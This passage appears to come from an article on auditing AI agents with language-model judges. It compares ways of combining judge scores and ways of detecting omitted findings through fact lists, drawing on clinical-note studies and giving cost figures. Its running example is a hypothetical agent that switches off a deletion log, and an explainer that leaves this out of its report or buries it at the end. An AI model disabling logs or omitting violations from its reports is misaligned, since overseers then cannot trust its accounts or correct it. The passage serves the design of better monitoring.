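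p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the separate parts. One score of 90% makes the total at least 90%, as with the maximum. But ten scores of 10% give a total of 65%, even though no single part is alarming. To reduce this noise, the system can use only the highest few scores. With the top three, the total would be 27%. The formula also assumes that the judge's doubts about different audit findings are independent, which is unlikely if they all come from one ambiguous rule.

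The mean still suits questions about general conduct, such as how carefully the agent worked. An auditor can report it alongside a separate verdict on whether any violation was serious enough to fail the agent.

### Checking facts from the record one by one

No way of combining scores can recover an event that the explainer left out, and judges often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact. The judges' paired discrimination (how reliably they scored a flawed note below its complete counterpart, where 0.50 is chance) was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

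The eight judge designs differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and whether it answered once or eight times. Asking eight times instead of once improved the figure for omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Averaging over several orders would probably not help more than this, because the omitted fact would be missing from every one.

In practice a judge has no complete note to compare against. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that had omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues argue that a question like "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" gives a judge something to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?"

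They built two detectors that use questions like these. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The next step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by seriousness. The model then checks the note for each remaining fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The second detector uses a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that tells the model to list the facts, check them and score the note out of 10. It flags a note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs. The detector worked only when the model could reason before answering.

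| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flags complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flags notes missing a critical fact | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per run on one note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its seriousness | A score |

Both detectors miss most omissions, but they are much better than the ordinary judges. The separate steps are more expensive and catch fewer omissions than the single prompt, but they show the reviewer which fact is missing. The single prompt gives only a low score, so the reviewer has to do more work to find the problem.

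The rule for combining the answers made a large difference. On a held-out set, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.1% of complete notes. Averaging the same answers into a coverage score, with a cut-off chosen to give the same false-alarm rate, caught only 7.6%. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so this supports judging serious omissions by the worst single answer, which is equivalent to taking a maximum.

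Asking for a separate answer on each fact also helped more than providing the list alone. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Using a similar list and requiring an answer for each fact raised it to 0.786.

In an audit, this approach can address both omission and late placement. The list comes from the record, so it can include step 53 even if the explanation doesn't. If the explanation mentions the deletion log in its last sentence, the checker looks for that specific fact and doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a late sentence. Software can then fail the agent for any confirmed critical violation on the list, whether or not the explanation mentions it. Each entry should cite its steps, as Petri's highlights do, so a person can confirm it.

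### How a fact list can fail

The model that writes the list can have position bias too. If it overlooks the end of the record, step 53 will be missing from both the list and the explanation. In a blind test, the model that Fox and colleagues used to list facts recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down from medical consultations, but a consultation is much shorter than many agents' logs. The auditor should have the model list facts segment by segment and test it by planting findings at different positions.

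Deciding which facts are critical is also difficult. Two models that graded the same details without a rubric agreed barely more than they would by chance, scoring 0.177 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662 on a larger set. Adding less serious facts to the flagging rule raised detection to 59.0%, but the rule then flagged 35.7% of complete notes.

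A model may also write a poor checklist. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) found that checklists by GPT-4o and other models missed critical items that experts had included, and contained subjective or overly broad items. For audits, people should at least write the list of rules and safeguards that the model must look for.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses past summaries to determine what belongs on the list. The researchers trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the records clinicians would cover. For a new admission, a language model checks the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the summary. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

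Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries without knowing which method had found them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's suspected omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance. A company could train a similar model on past audit reports, but it might learn the auditors' biases. Because OmitEHR's inputs include each sentence's position in its note, an audit version trained on reports by people who skimmed the end of records could learn to rank late steps lower.

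Both detectors also usually missed an omitted fact when the note still mentioned it elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the detector with separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. An audit explanation could mention "the period without deletion logging" in a closing remark without reporting that the agent switched the log off. The checklist should therefore require the explanation to state who did what, and at which step.

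*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary contains a fact without asking a judge. It changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the same summary. If an explanation reports that the agent switched off the log, its probability should fall when the record is changed to show that the log stayed on.

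They tested this method on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair covered a chosen fact and the other omitted it. Depending on the model, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of giving an omitting summary a higher omission score than a covering one. The best method that did not alter the source reached 64%. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the scores, and correcting for this lowered the range to 59–62%. The auditor also has to know which fact to alter, so the method is better suited to planted findings than to unknown ones.

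Fox and colleagues' results only partly carry over, even to real clinical notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the detector with separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes without a confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. With a new cut-off chosen on these notes, its rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. An auditor would probably need to reset the cut-off on real explanations too. The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the detector with separate steps, although they have released their prompts and benchmark data.

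A fact list doesn't replace a faithfulness check. The coverage score from the separate steps had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered facts, because an invented statement doesn't remove any true ones. The single prompt scored 0.978 on the same task.

### Choosing a correction

An auditor who doesn't have the record can only reorder the findings or judge them separately. Separate judging is better when one clear violation should decide the verdict, and reordering is better when the judge has to weigh independent findings together. Both use far fewer tokens than making a fact list. If an explanation and its instructions take 3,000 tokens, reading it in four orders takes 12,000. Judging ten findings separately, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens for each finding, takes 21,000. Making a fact list requires at least one more reading of the record, which could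 be 300,000 tokens, although the auditor can reuse the list for every explanation of that record.

When the record is available, a fact list usually helps more than averaging over several orders because it can catch omissions. In the invented audit chain, the explainer omits 30% of late findings and the whole audit detects 59.5% of them. If averaging raised the judge's rate for late findings from 85% to 90%, the audit would detect 63%. A fact list that caught a quarter of the omitted findings would add 7.5 points, so using both would raise detection to 70.5%.

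Whether this is worth the money depends on what a missed finding would cost. Suppose 2% of explanations omit a serious finding, and a fact list catches a quarter of these omissions, or one in every 200 audits. The check costs $2 per audit. It also raises a false alarm in 3% of audits. Each false alarm takes $50 of a reviewer's time, which adds an average of $1.50 per audit. The company spends $3.50 per audit in total, or about $700 for each serious omission it finds. It might reasonably skip the check when an agent only reformats documents, but use it whenever an agent can delete customer data.
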